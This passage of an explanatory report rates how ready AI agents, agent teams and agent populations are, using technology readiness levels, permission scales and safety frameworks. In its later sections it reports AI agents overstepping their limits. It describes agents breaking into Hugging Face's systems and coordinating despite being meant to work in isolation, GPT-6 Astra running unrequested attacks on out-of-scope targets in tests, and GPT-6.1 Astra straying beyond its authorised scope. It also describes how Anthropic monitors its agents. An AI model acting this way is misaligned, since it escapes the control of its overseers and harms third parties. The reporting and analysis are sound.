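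By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. In one, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the feature worked in test builds but broke in the version that customers would use. The two reviewing agents were copies of the same model as the agent that wrote the code, which may limit how many faults they catch. If each reviewer independently missed 20% of faults, both would miss only 4%. If they tended to miss the same faults, they would both miss closer to 20%.

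This project supports TRL 7 for the team of agents. Their work on a widely used program had real consequences, so it was more than a simulation. But Sumner changed the workflows as he went and used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, so this was a prototype rather than a finished system that had passed its own acceptance tests. Level 8 would require a fixed version of the workflow to meet its targets on a full range of such projects. Bun itself may well deserve level 9 because people have been running it for months, but that isn't evidence of how well the agents would do their next translation.

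The rating also applies only to similar jobs. The agents had an existing program to copy and an unusually thorough set of tests that did not depend on the programming language. A company with a poorly tested payroll program couldn't rely on the same result, because more faults could go unnoticed until payday. Some shorter fixed workflows may already qualify for a rating of 8 or 9 if their operators have suitable records.

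### Teams that make their own plans

The rating of 4 to 5 for open-ended teamwork is based mainly on benchmarks, which support level 5 at most. The agent teams that Kim and colleagues tested worked together on demanding tasks, but even the best design failed on more than half of them. The Bun port is weak evidence of such teamwork because a person chose each stage and intervened when the agents' division of work broke down.

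A team of agents can reach a high readiness level without outperforming a single agent. If three agents settle refunds reliably for a year, they are ready, even if one agent could have done the same work for a third of the price. The comparison still matters to buyers, because a single agent is cheaper to run and easier to test and stop, so a team is worth choosing only if it does clearly better.

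In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents coordinated on a large scale in the real world, but this doesn't raise the readiness rating, because nobody had defined that task, set requirements for it or shown that people could keep the agents within their limits.

### Message and payment protocols

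Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange requests. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, provides one, whereas the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. With Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a description of what it can do, another agent sends it a task, and the two exchange updates and results in an agreed format. A customer's personal assistant could use such a protocol to ask a shop's refund agent for a refund.

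Payments need more than an agreed format, because a seller has to know that the buyer authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates for this. A customer might sign a mandate that lets an assistant buy running shoes in size 42 for up to £80. The seller and the payment company can then check the signature and the limit, and the signed record helps settle any later dispute.

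The protocols solve a narrower problem than negotiation. The mandate is still valid if the assistant pays £79.99 for shoes that cost £60 elsewhere, and a correctly formatted message can still be false. A payment protocol could therefore be at level 9 while the agents that use it are still at level 4.

### Negotiation agents, then and now

The table sets new ratings for 2026 beside the ones that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave negotiation agents in 2022.

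| Setting | TRL in 2022 | TRL in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents, with fixed trading rules | 9 | 9 |
| Similar agents, with complicated rules that may change | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Different kinds of agents and people, some of whom may lie | 1 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

In the simplest setting, an agent can do well by choosing the best immediate move and assuming that everyone else does the same. Programs already traded shares and currencies this way, and others placed last-second bids on eBay. Many needed only a few hand-written rules and no AI. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues questioned whether trading bots make money for their owners, but the rating of 9 still holds because a program can be completely ready to trade and still lose money.

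When the rules are complicated, the best immediate move may leave everyone stuck, as when two agents each wait for the other to commit first. In 2022, work on this problem was still at the research and prototype stage. Language models help with one part of it because they can read a changed rule in ordinary language, whereas older agents needed a programmer to translate it into code. But reading a rule is easier than finding a good strategy under it, so only the lower end of the range of readiness levels rises.

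In the hardest setting, participants may bluff, form alliances, change their aims or behave irrationally, and an agent has to estimate what the others know and want. By 2022, researchers had tried this mainly in theory, in games and in restricted simulations. Language models have since made prototypes much easier to build because they can discuss an offer with a person or another agent without a fixed list of moves. A developer can connect all the parts of a trade with a message protocol and a payment protocol, which supports level 4 if the parts work together in the laboratory.

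The failures that Pitre and colleagues found are a reason for caution, because agents that abandon correct answers when their own teammates disagree may also give in to an opponent who is merely persistent. For example, the refund agent might be allowed to offer up to £20 to settle a complaint. A customer's agent could argue with it for hours, at almost no cost to the customer. An assessor would want to know how often the refund agent reveals its £20 limit, how often it exceeds the limit, and whether it settles for more than an employee would.

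For a rating above 4, developers would need to publish such results from a realistic market, with opponents they hadn't chosen. The rating should list those opponents as part of the test conditions, because an agent that bargains well against this year's assistants may do badly against next year's, even if its own model and harness stay the same. The usual switchback rule doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to changes in the rated system.

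## How ready are populations of thousands or millions of interacting agents?

A practical test of whether agents form an interacting population is whether removing most of them would change what happens to the rest. Thousands of agents trying to buy the same concert tickets pass this test, because each buyer's result depends on what the other agents do. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, but the copies of the model that answer them are not an interacting population, since half the users could leave tomorrow and the other half would get the same answers.

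Large numbers of agent copies are already deployed, but populations of interacting agents are much less ready. A count of agents doesn't distinguish between the two. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They work for one company and probably share some of its code, so they are closer to a population than ChatGPT's copies are. But if most of them do separate tasks for separate employees, they provide little evidence about how thousands of agents behave as a group.

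Anthropic watches for group effects. One monitor screens every action before it is taken, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

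Copies of an agent can become an interacting population without anyone planning it. OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July to work in isolation, but hundreds of them coordinated. More ordinary cases are also likely. Assistants that book tables for separate customers start to affect one another once enough of them try to book the same restaurant for the same night.

Whether agents form a population depends on how they interact as well as how many there are. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) sorts AI systems for social science into six levels, which are unrelated to TRLs. At level 4, several agents divide tasks and negotiate. At level 5, many agents adapt to one another and can develop norms that nobody programmed.

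Three claims about populations need separate ratings, which are again working judgements.

| Claim | TRL | What is missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people show how a real population would behave | 4 to 5 | Predictions made in advance that match real people and survive a change of model or prompt |
| Thousands of agents with different owners meet and trade freely in an open market | 3 to 4 | A realistic test at full size, with dishonest participants and targets for the whole market |
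| A population of agents performs a function that people depend on, such as allocating goods | 2 to 3 | A proof of concept with thousands of agents |

### Simulated people

To simulate a population, researchers give each agent a persona, such as a retired nurse in a small town. They let the agents answer questions or talk to one another, and then study the combined result. A well-known Stanford experiment in 2023 used 25 agents. Later simulators are far larger, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) cites OASIS, which can run a million. Running that many agents is an achievement in computing, but it doesn't show that they behave like people.

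*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes a platform for automating social research and checks it against an experiment with 120 people. The sizes of the main effects among the agents had a correlation of 0.915 with those among the people. The two sets of effects therefore followed a closely similar pattern, but a correlation doesn't show whether they were the same size. It would still have been 0.915 if every effect among the agents had been three times as large. The paper recommends larger human samples and including real people in studies of the extremes of a population.

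Extreme behaviour is hard to simulate because simulated people tend to be too similar. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that this lack of variety limits what researchers can claim, and that simulations are mainly useful for finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses. Suppose a shop simulates a thousand customers to predict what will happen if it cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. The simulated customers might all complain a little, while most real customers might not care and 2% might organise a boycott. The simulation would then miss the 2% on whom the shop's decision depends.

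Simulated people may also stay in situations that real people would leave. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated a human experiment with LLM agents, using markets where sellers know more than buyers, as when a mechanic diagnoses a driver's car. In some versions, buyers kept approaching sellers even though they would have earned more by not trading, and some sellers traded at a loss. Such a simulation could fail to show a market collapsing because customers give up.

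Researchers can check simulations more easily against published findings, as *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) does for security and privacy. But a model may have seen those findings in training, and a match would then reflect memorization more than insight. Correct predictions about an experiment that nobody has run yet would be better evidence. Researchers should also repeat each simulation with another model and reworded personas, because a result that disappears under these changes is probably a product of the set-up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks in its title.

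The experiment with 120 people supports level 5 for the question it tested. For most other questions, the parts work together only in a laboratory, which supports level 4. A narrower claim, that researchers can use simulations to find ideas to test on real people, would deserve a higher rating because a wrong idea would lead only to one more experiment.

### Markets where agents meet

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft where assistants for customers meet agents for businesses. The assistants search for restaurants or building contractors, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. For each transaction, a customer's gain is

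*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the order's value to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 if the order meets every requirement, but loses $18 if the restaurant lacks the parking they asked for.

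When the assistants received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gains close to the best possible. When the assistants had to search for themselves, most of the commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. As the list of search results grew from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a decline with scale, but they changed the length of the list, not the number of agents.

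All the models also favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. This matters little in a single purchase, since the first offer may be good. But if every assistant does it, a restaurant gains more from replying a second faster than from cutting prices or improving its food. A developer who tested one assistant at a time would probably record a few slightly poor choices and miss the effect on competition.

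The models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market had only 400 agents, which could not learn from earlier purchases. This evidence supports level 4 at most. An open market can't be readier than the bargaining inside it, which is also at level 3 to 4.

A few tests have used real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded on behalf of the company's employees for a week. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Buy, Hire, and Pay Other Agents* (2026) reports totals of 69 people, 186 deals and more than $4,000. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) reports that agents at a one-day event in Abu Dhabi bought coffee and paid one another for services, spending just over $1,000. Both groups were far too small to show what thousands of agents would do, and the colleagues in *Project Deal* had less reason to cheat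 one another than strangers would.

Agents already make large numbers of small payments. By late April 2026, about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million payments through x402, a protocol for paying in digital currency, Tech Times reports. The payments totaled roughly $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each. On a single blockchain, over 87% of payments were for ten cents or less, according to a later count by the analysis firm Chainalysis, reported in wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*.

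An agent that pays a fixed price of three cents for a weather report hardly affects the next agent that buys one, so these figures describe many separate buyers more than a population. Level 7 or higher seems fair for the narrow claim that agents can pay fixed prices for digital services. Shopping on people's behalf is at an earlier stage. OpenAI withdrew its first checkout inside ChatGPT in March after about 12 of Shopify's merchants had used it, and later launched a wallet that works through shops' own checkouts. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) quotes a survey in which only 31% of consumers said they would probably let an agent buy something without a review.

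### How autonomous was Moltbook?

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in January 2026 and became famous within days, when agents appeared to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity. Meta bought it in March.

The site had over 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 had posted or commented by 6 October. Security researchers traced the registered accounts to about 17,000 people. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 at the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

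Those agents wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and their overall activity looks much like that of a human forum. A few posts attract most of the comments, and interest in a post fades at a similar rate. Upvotes are an exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many (10 to the power of 0.79). The similarities don't prove that agents influence one another as people do, because the site's ranking of popular posts could produce much of them.

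*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. A person who tells an agent to post disturbs that rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. For gaps averaging four hours, a standard deviation of one hour gives 0.25, which suggests the agent was posting on a timer, while a standard deviation of six hours gives 1.5, which suggests a person was prompting it.

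Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts that posted within fractions of a second of each other wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened.

Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with attentive owners should therefore have returned first, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. The method is still rough. Two other signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's profile, had no significant relation to timing. Li takes this to mean that they measure different kinds of influence, but it could also mean that timing is a poor measure. As *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, even an agent with regular timing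 is influenced by its owner, who writes the files that set its personality and posting rules.

Despite eight months of public operation, Moltbook seems to support level 7 at most, and only for the claim that agents can post and reply on a shared site. It had no stated task beyond posting and provides no evidence that a population of agents can do useful work. Its security was also very poor for the first few days. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes an unprotected database that exposed 1.5 million access keys, which anyone could have used to post as any agent.

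### Functions that people depend on

Many countries use a central procedure to match doctors with hospitals or pupils with schools. In one common version, applicants apply to their first choice, each hospital or school provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. This repeats until the matches stop changing. Agents could state people's preferences in such a procedure, or replace it by negotiating directly.

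*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tests both ideas. In its negotiation markets, five agents on each side exchange messages for up to 30 rounds, which allows 25 possible pairs. The US system for junior doctors fills tens of thousands of posts a year. A market with 30,000 agents on each side would have 900 million possible pairs, so agents would have to choose whom to approach. Small tests don't cover that choice, so they support level 3 for the mechanism but level 2 for the mechanism at the size people would need.

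This low rating applies to agents that read messages, interpret their owners' wishes and can be persuaded to act. The computer programs that already make a large share of stock exchange trades are rated separately, because they mostly follow narrow strategies under fixed rules, and trading agents have long been at level 9 for that task. Stock markets are still the best precedent for what can go wrong when many agents interact.

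### Why ready agents can make an unready population

Suppose 1,000 shops each use the refund agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any day. The average is ten failures a day, whether or not the agents fail together.

| How failures are related | Average per day | Ordinary day | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | About 10 | More than 25, less than once a century |
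| Partly shared: a 0.1% daily chance that all fail, plus separate failures | 10 | About 9 | All 1,000, about once in 1,000 days |
| Fully shared | 10 | 0 | All 1,000, about once in 100 days |

A payment company that can handle 50 broken shops at once is safe in the first case but will eventually be overwhelmed in the other two. The middle case is the easiest to misjudge, because a 60-day trial would have only a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of including a day with the shared failure. Running the trial with 10,000 shops would not improve that chance, because more shops don't add more days. The trial would have to last about eight years to have a 95% chance of including the shared failure.

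Agents that use the same model, payment service or instructions can share a failure. Moltbook's agents all follow files that the site publishes, and *Form Without Function* (2026) examines whether changing those files shifts the behaviour of the whole site. Buying agents from several suppliers reduces the risk but may not remove it. Bansal and colleagues tested models from competing companies, and every model favoured the first proposal.

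Feedback can turn a harmless rule into a large error. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs. One set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% per round, until a textbook about flies was listed at more than $23 million. At that rate, a $100 book reaches that price in just over 50 rounds. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program against a rival whose price stayed fixed.

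Some effects depend on the number of agents. A million assistants checking a booking site every second may bring it down, though a hundred would cause no trouble. Norms also need a group large enough for habits to spread. Collusion doesn't seem to need a large group, since Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two agents were enough. Assessors should therefore test for collusion in small groups first, where it takes fewer resources to find, and then check whether it persists or worsens as the group grows.

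### What would a relevant environment be?

A relevant environment for the refund agent is a copy of the shop's system with difficult customers. An environment for a population would also have to reproduce the other agents, including how many there are, which models they use, how many lie, and how they change their behaviour after a bad deal. It should include shocks, such as an update that reaches half the agents overnight.

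The targets must also describe the whole group, because a market could meet every target for individual agents while three of them end up with nearly all the money. *Diagon* (2026), a testbed in which agents hire each other, measures how unequal the agents' final balances are, how far a few agents dominate the completed contracts, and how often agents built on different models trade with one another.

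Unlike people, agents can be copied exactly, so developers can run tests with thousands of copies of the real participants. The main obstacle is cost. The benchmark attempts that Kapoor and colleagues ran cost about $1.84 each. At that price, a single run with 100,000 agents that each do one task would cost about $184,000. Each run counts as only one result about the population, so the 299 straight successes needed to show 99% reliability would cost about $55 million. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but no simulation can include the tricks that the agents' real owners will invent once money is at stake, as some did on Moltbook.

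A large simulation can therefore support level 6, but evidence for level 7 has to come from a real market that starts small. An operator might admit 100 agents, then 1,000, then 10,000, waiting at each size until group-wide measures stabilize. The rating should include the largest population tested, because a result for 10,000 agents is weak evidence about a million.

From 2016 to 2018, US financial regulators tested larger price steps on the shares of about 1,200 smaller companies and compared them with a control group. An operator of agent markets could similarly run several separate markets and change the rules in only some of them. Splitting the agents within one market would work less well, because agents under the new rules would affect the others.

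### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges also prepare for failures that did not appear in trials. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. These circuit breakers respond to the whole market, so they work even when every trader is following its own rules correctly.

Limits on individual agents can't prevent large combined losses. Digiday reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. This limits each customer's loss, but if a shared fault made 100,000 agents each spend $200 on the same useless product, the total would still be $20 million. A payment company could also pause purchases of an item when total spending on it reaches, say, ten times its normal rate.

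Circuit-breaker thresholds are hard to choose. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The circuit breakers did not trigger because they then required a fall of at least 10%. In January 2016, China introduced a tighter system, with a pause at 5% and closure at 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, and regulators then suspended it. Traders may have rushed to sell before the pause, making the falls worse. Agents could learn to do the same, so assessors should test the circuit breaker together with the population it is meant to stop.

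Someone also needs the power to stop the whole population. An exchange can halt all trading, and Anthropic can stop its internal agents, whose every action it monitors. In an open network spread over many websites and payment services, there may be nobody who can stop all the agents. Even when someone can, a pause is safe only if people can wait. Shareholders can go 15 minutes without trading, but if agents assigned hospital beds, staff would have to be ready to take over as soon as the agents stopped.

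## When is a capable system still not ready for use?

The refund agent could pass every acceptance test at a shop where nobody has the authority to switch it off. By the standard definitions it would be at level 8, but the shop would be unwise to use it. Specialists disagree about whether to lower the rating in a case like this or leave it alone and report the danger separately. Some companies instead use separate scales for what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do.

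### The case for keeping safety out

The Joint Research Centre (2022) treated risk and readiness separately in its comments on an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. It asked for criteria that reflect the danger a system's intended use poses to fundamental rights. Under another heading, it welcomed the use of TRLs to describe maturity.

The best argument for rating readiness separately from risk is that risk depends on the use. The same face recognition software can unlock a phone or pick out protesters in a crowd. If a single number covered both readiness and risk, a 4 could mean that nobody has tested the system properly or that it works well and is dangerous. More testing would address the first problem but not the second.

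European practice doesn't separate the two completely. Vasquez and colleagues took the regulatory limit in their formula from the European version of level 8, so a safety authority can already limit a rating.

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) also favors a second scale, the Ethics Readiness Level, which is linked to the TRL and measures how prepared a technology is for detailed ethical study. A high level means that the technology is definite enough for ethicists to examine closely, not that it is ethical. The ethicists may then conclude that nobody should use it.

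### The defence scale

Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) take the opposite view in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*. On their AI Readiness Level, a system must meet minimum standards on five criteria before it can advance. This scheme is different from the unified scale, although the two share an abbreviation. Browne and Bailey (2025) explain the criteria in more detail in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, and the examples below are mostly adapted from theirs.

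| Criterion | What assessors check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and ethical limits | A weapon that circles in search of targets looks for them in a no-strike zone |
| Justified confidence | Whether test results, including results under stress, support trust in the system | A target recogniser works in clear weather, but nobody has tried it in fog |
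| Governance | Whether somebody controls changes, monitors the system and can stop it | The contract gives the military no right to inspect or update the model |
| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data cover real conditions | A drone about to fly in winter has learned only from summer images |
| Human readiness | Whether operators know when to rely on the system and when to step in | Staff follow a planning tool blindly, or ignore it |

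Vasquez and colleagues report that some TRL 9 systems scored as low as level 1 on this scale. Those scores come from Browne and colleagues, who applied the scale to hypothetical systems, so they show how far the two scales can diverge but not how many real TRL 9 products are unsafe.

The argument for including safety in the readiness level is that people act on that number. Browne and Bailey note that an AI system can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A programme manager with a deadline may see the 7 and approve the next stage without opening the separate safety report. If a system must meet safety requirements to reach TRL 7, the manager is less likely to overlook them. As under the minimum rule, strong performance then can't make up for a missing emergency stop.

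The scale has practical weaknesses, several of which Browne and Bailey acknowledge. They call alignment "partly a normative judgment" and leave the pass marks to whoever applies the framework, so two panels could disagree about the same weapon. A programme may have an ethics board and an audit procedure that have little effect in practice. Building enough statistical confidence in a system might take thousands of simulated flights.

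Some criteria are also stricter than others. Browne and Bailey would let a commander with an urgent need deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, if the shortfall is known and someone has planned for it. But they say a low score for alignment or confidence should sometimes stop deployment. It would help to decide in advance which shortfalls a commander may accept, because the pressure to accept them will be greatest in an emergency.

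Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because justified confidence largely repeats the stricter American reading of a relevant environment, which already requires tests under the most stressing conditions. The larger additions are alignment, governance and the readiness of the people involved. Alignment is probably the hardest of these to assess for agents. Browne and Bailey wrote about narrow systems under human supervision. An agent with email, a browser and a payment tool has many more ways to exceed its instructions than a target recogniser.

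Hsu and colleagues offer a milder version of the same idea. In their profiles for bank agents, a failed safety requirement blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high. This gives the bank a clear refusal without describing a mature but dangerous agent as immature.

### Capability apart from permission

Companies separate ability from authority when they manage people. A new accountant may be competent to approve a large payment but still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5.

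| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy: what people let it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Carry out a single task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend actions that people then carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task a person has defined | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval, a way to undo actions or other safeguards |
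| 4 | Break an open-ended goal into steps and coordinate tools | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make decisions under agreed policies without routine human involvement |

Assessors rate capability first, and the result sets the highest autonomy they may consider. An agent at capability level C4 can have autonomy level A4 at most. Assessors then judge whether the risk is acceptable and lower the autonomy if it isn't. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system before anyone uses it.

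One of ExxonMobil's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to other agents that locate a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Each of these agents reaches only C3, but together they can pursue an open-ended goal, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4.

They allow it only A3, where a person approves the important actions, because a careless repair job could corrupt data in other systems. This is workable because staff can check the repaired data against an independent record and reverse the repair. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and its capability rating would stay the same.

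A second system, rated C3, helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports from oil and gas fields each year. It could run at A3 but is only allowed to advise (A2). Nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and if an engineer installs equipment of the wrong size down a well, the mistake can't be undone.

The two systems show only that a company can apply the scales. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the systems also show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error counts and no comparison with agents approved in another way.

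The link between the scales is also doubtful. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tightly limited, but their own table allows a C1 system no more than A1. Hsu and colleagues describe a model that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under preset rules with no person involved. If that model only recognises patterns, it is at C1, and the table would require a person to call it for every payment. A narrow task can make autonomy safer, so the upper limit should probably depend on the task as well as the agent's general ability.

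Neither scale replaces a TRL. An agent might show C4 behaviour in a single laboratory demonstration, but a buyer couldn't tell from the C4 level how often the agent fails or whether anyone has tried it on real work.

### CAGE-1's deployment levels

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, an independent technical report, separates capability from trust but then combines permission and proof of control in a single set of deployment levels:

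- Level 0: the agent runs only in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with no sensitive data and no tools that change anything outside it.
- Level 1: it finds and summarises approved information.
- Level 2: it prepares actions, and a person approves them.
- Level 3: it carries out limited actions within set rules, under monitoring.
- Level 4: it carries out approved workflows, and the company can prove afterwards that the controls worked.

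These levels can move in the opposite direction from TRLs, even though they look like a short readiness scale. The table applies three scales to invented versions of the refund agent, each with its own history.

| Version | Allowed autonomy | CAGE-1 level | TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises past orders for an employee, in monitored use for a year | A2 | 1 | 9 |
| Prepares refunds for an employee to approve, finished and fully tested | A3 | 2 | 8 |
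| Pays up to £500 without approval, in a live trial | A4 | 3 | 7 |

The first version has the best record and the lowest CAGE-1 level because the shop asks it to do less. A buyer who took level 1 to mean "immature" would reject the most proven product of the three.

CAGE-1 is more useful for its tests of what happens just before an action takes effect. In one example, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may create payment requests, but anything above $50,000 needs a second person's approval, so the agent may prepare the payment but must not send it yet. The evaluator checks that the payment was held, that the system recorded the reason, and that the same request goes through once somebody has approved it. The last check is needed because an agent that blocked every payment would pass the first one.

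Assessors score 12 aspects of control, such as authority, memory and failure behaviour, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and provable). High-risk aspects should score at least 3 before the agent goes into production. Sure presents large improvements in the finance agent's scores under the heading "Observed difference", but describes the cases as illustrative, so the improvements are what the framework is meant to achieve. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents before wider use.

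### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026 test these approaches. On 1 September, the company said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

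On the TRL scale, the two versions are separate units of assessment because their permissions differ. The released version might reach level 8 for a particular office task if it had passed the right tests. The unrestricted version, which a few testers are using, is at level 7 at most for cyber work. But immaturity was not why OpenAI restricted it. A fully proven tool for breaking into computers would need tighter restrictions, so a TRL alone would mislead buyers.

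The defence scale doesn't fit well either. Its alignment criterion concerns whether a system does what its commander wants, but a system that did what its user wanted would also be useful to a criminal. Governance would have to cover this kind of misuse.

The unrestricted model also had an alignment problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Such an agent should fail an alignment gate. The result doesn't measure the failure rate of the released product, which has its classifiers switched on, but it does show that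 the product's safety may depend heavily on them.

Separate ratings for capability and permission describe this release best, since the public and the testers have much the same model with different permissions. But levels A1 to A5 record how closely people supervise an agent, while OpenAI restricted who may use certain functions, so an assessor would also need to list the permitted users and actions.

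The second decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI appears not to have announced a new release date by 7 October.

Even someone who wants to keep safety out of readiness ratings should give this model a low one. A proper claim about an agent lists the actions it must not take, so an agent that takes them has failed its acceptance tests and can't reach level 8. Permission levels help less, because they only work if the agent obeys them or something outside it enforces them. Moving such a model from A4 to A3 on paper would achieve little if it kept the same payment tool and login. A company could make A2 safer by removing every tool that can act, so that the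 model could do nothing worse than give bad advice.

These cases suggest that the rating should reflect any safety failure that makes the claim about the task false, such as exceeding a payment limit or ignoring an emergency stop. They also suggest stating next to the rating whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for which users. The record for the third refund agent in the table above might then read "TRL 7, allowed autonomy A4, high risk".

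Assessors could take the last entry from a separate risk scheme such as ARC. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 aspects of risk, including how many people a failure could affect and whether anyone can undo it. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, however low its other scores are. This prevents low scores from averaging out a serious danger, but it makes the top tier very broad. For example, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores a 3 even if it can pay out only £5.

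Liu and colleagues also average the scores, which they say helps separate low risk from medium. Under their published rules, the average can't change the result, because an average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already moves the agent out of the lowest tier.

### Ready, on sale, in use and profitable

A system can be safe, permitted and fully tested and still find few buyers. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency created the Commercial Readiness Index in 2014 because a proven energy technology may still lack customers, finance or suitable regulation. The index has six levels, which are adapted here to refund agents using invented examples.

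| Level | State of the market | Refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product may work, but its commercial case is unproven | A developer promises savings and has no paying customers |
| 2 | A first small commercial trial | One shop pays, and the developer covers part of the cost |
| 3 | Sales grow with special support | More shops buy at prices that investors subsidise |
| 4 | Several commercial uses, with public data on performance and cost | Shops publish error rates and savings |
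| 5 | Competition drives wide use | Rival suppliers compete on price and quality |
| 6 | Lenders and investors treat it as a familiar, well-understood purchase | A bank finances it as readily as a new till system |

Assessors look at eight indicators: regulation, public acceptance, technical performance, costs, revenue, the supply chain and its skills, market opportunities, and the maturity of the companies involved. Technical performance is only one of these, so a TRL 9 product can easily be at commercial level 2.

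Coding agents whose work people review are probably at level 4 to 5. Several large companies compete to sell them, which fits level 5, but there is still little of the independent data on customer gains that even level 4 requires. Agents that shop on people's behalf are at a lower level, as OpenAI's withdrawal of its first ChatGPT checkout suggests.

Surveys from 2026 show that availability, use and benefit can differ widely. Any American firm with an internet connection can buy access to an AI model, but the share of firms answering yes to the US Census Bureau's question about AI use rose from 18% to only 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace of half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%, though adoption rarely follows a straight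 line.

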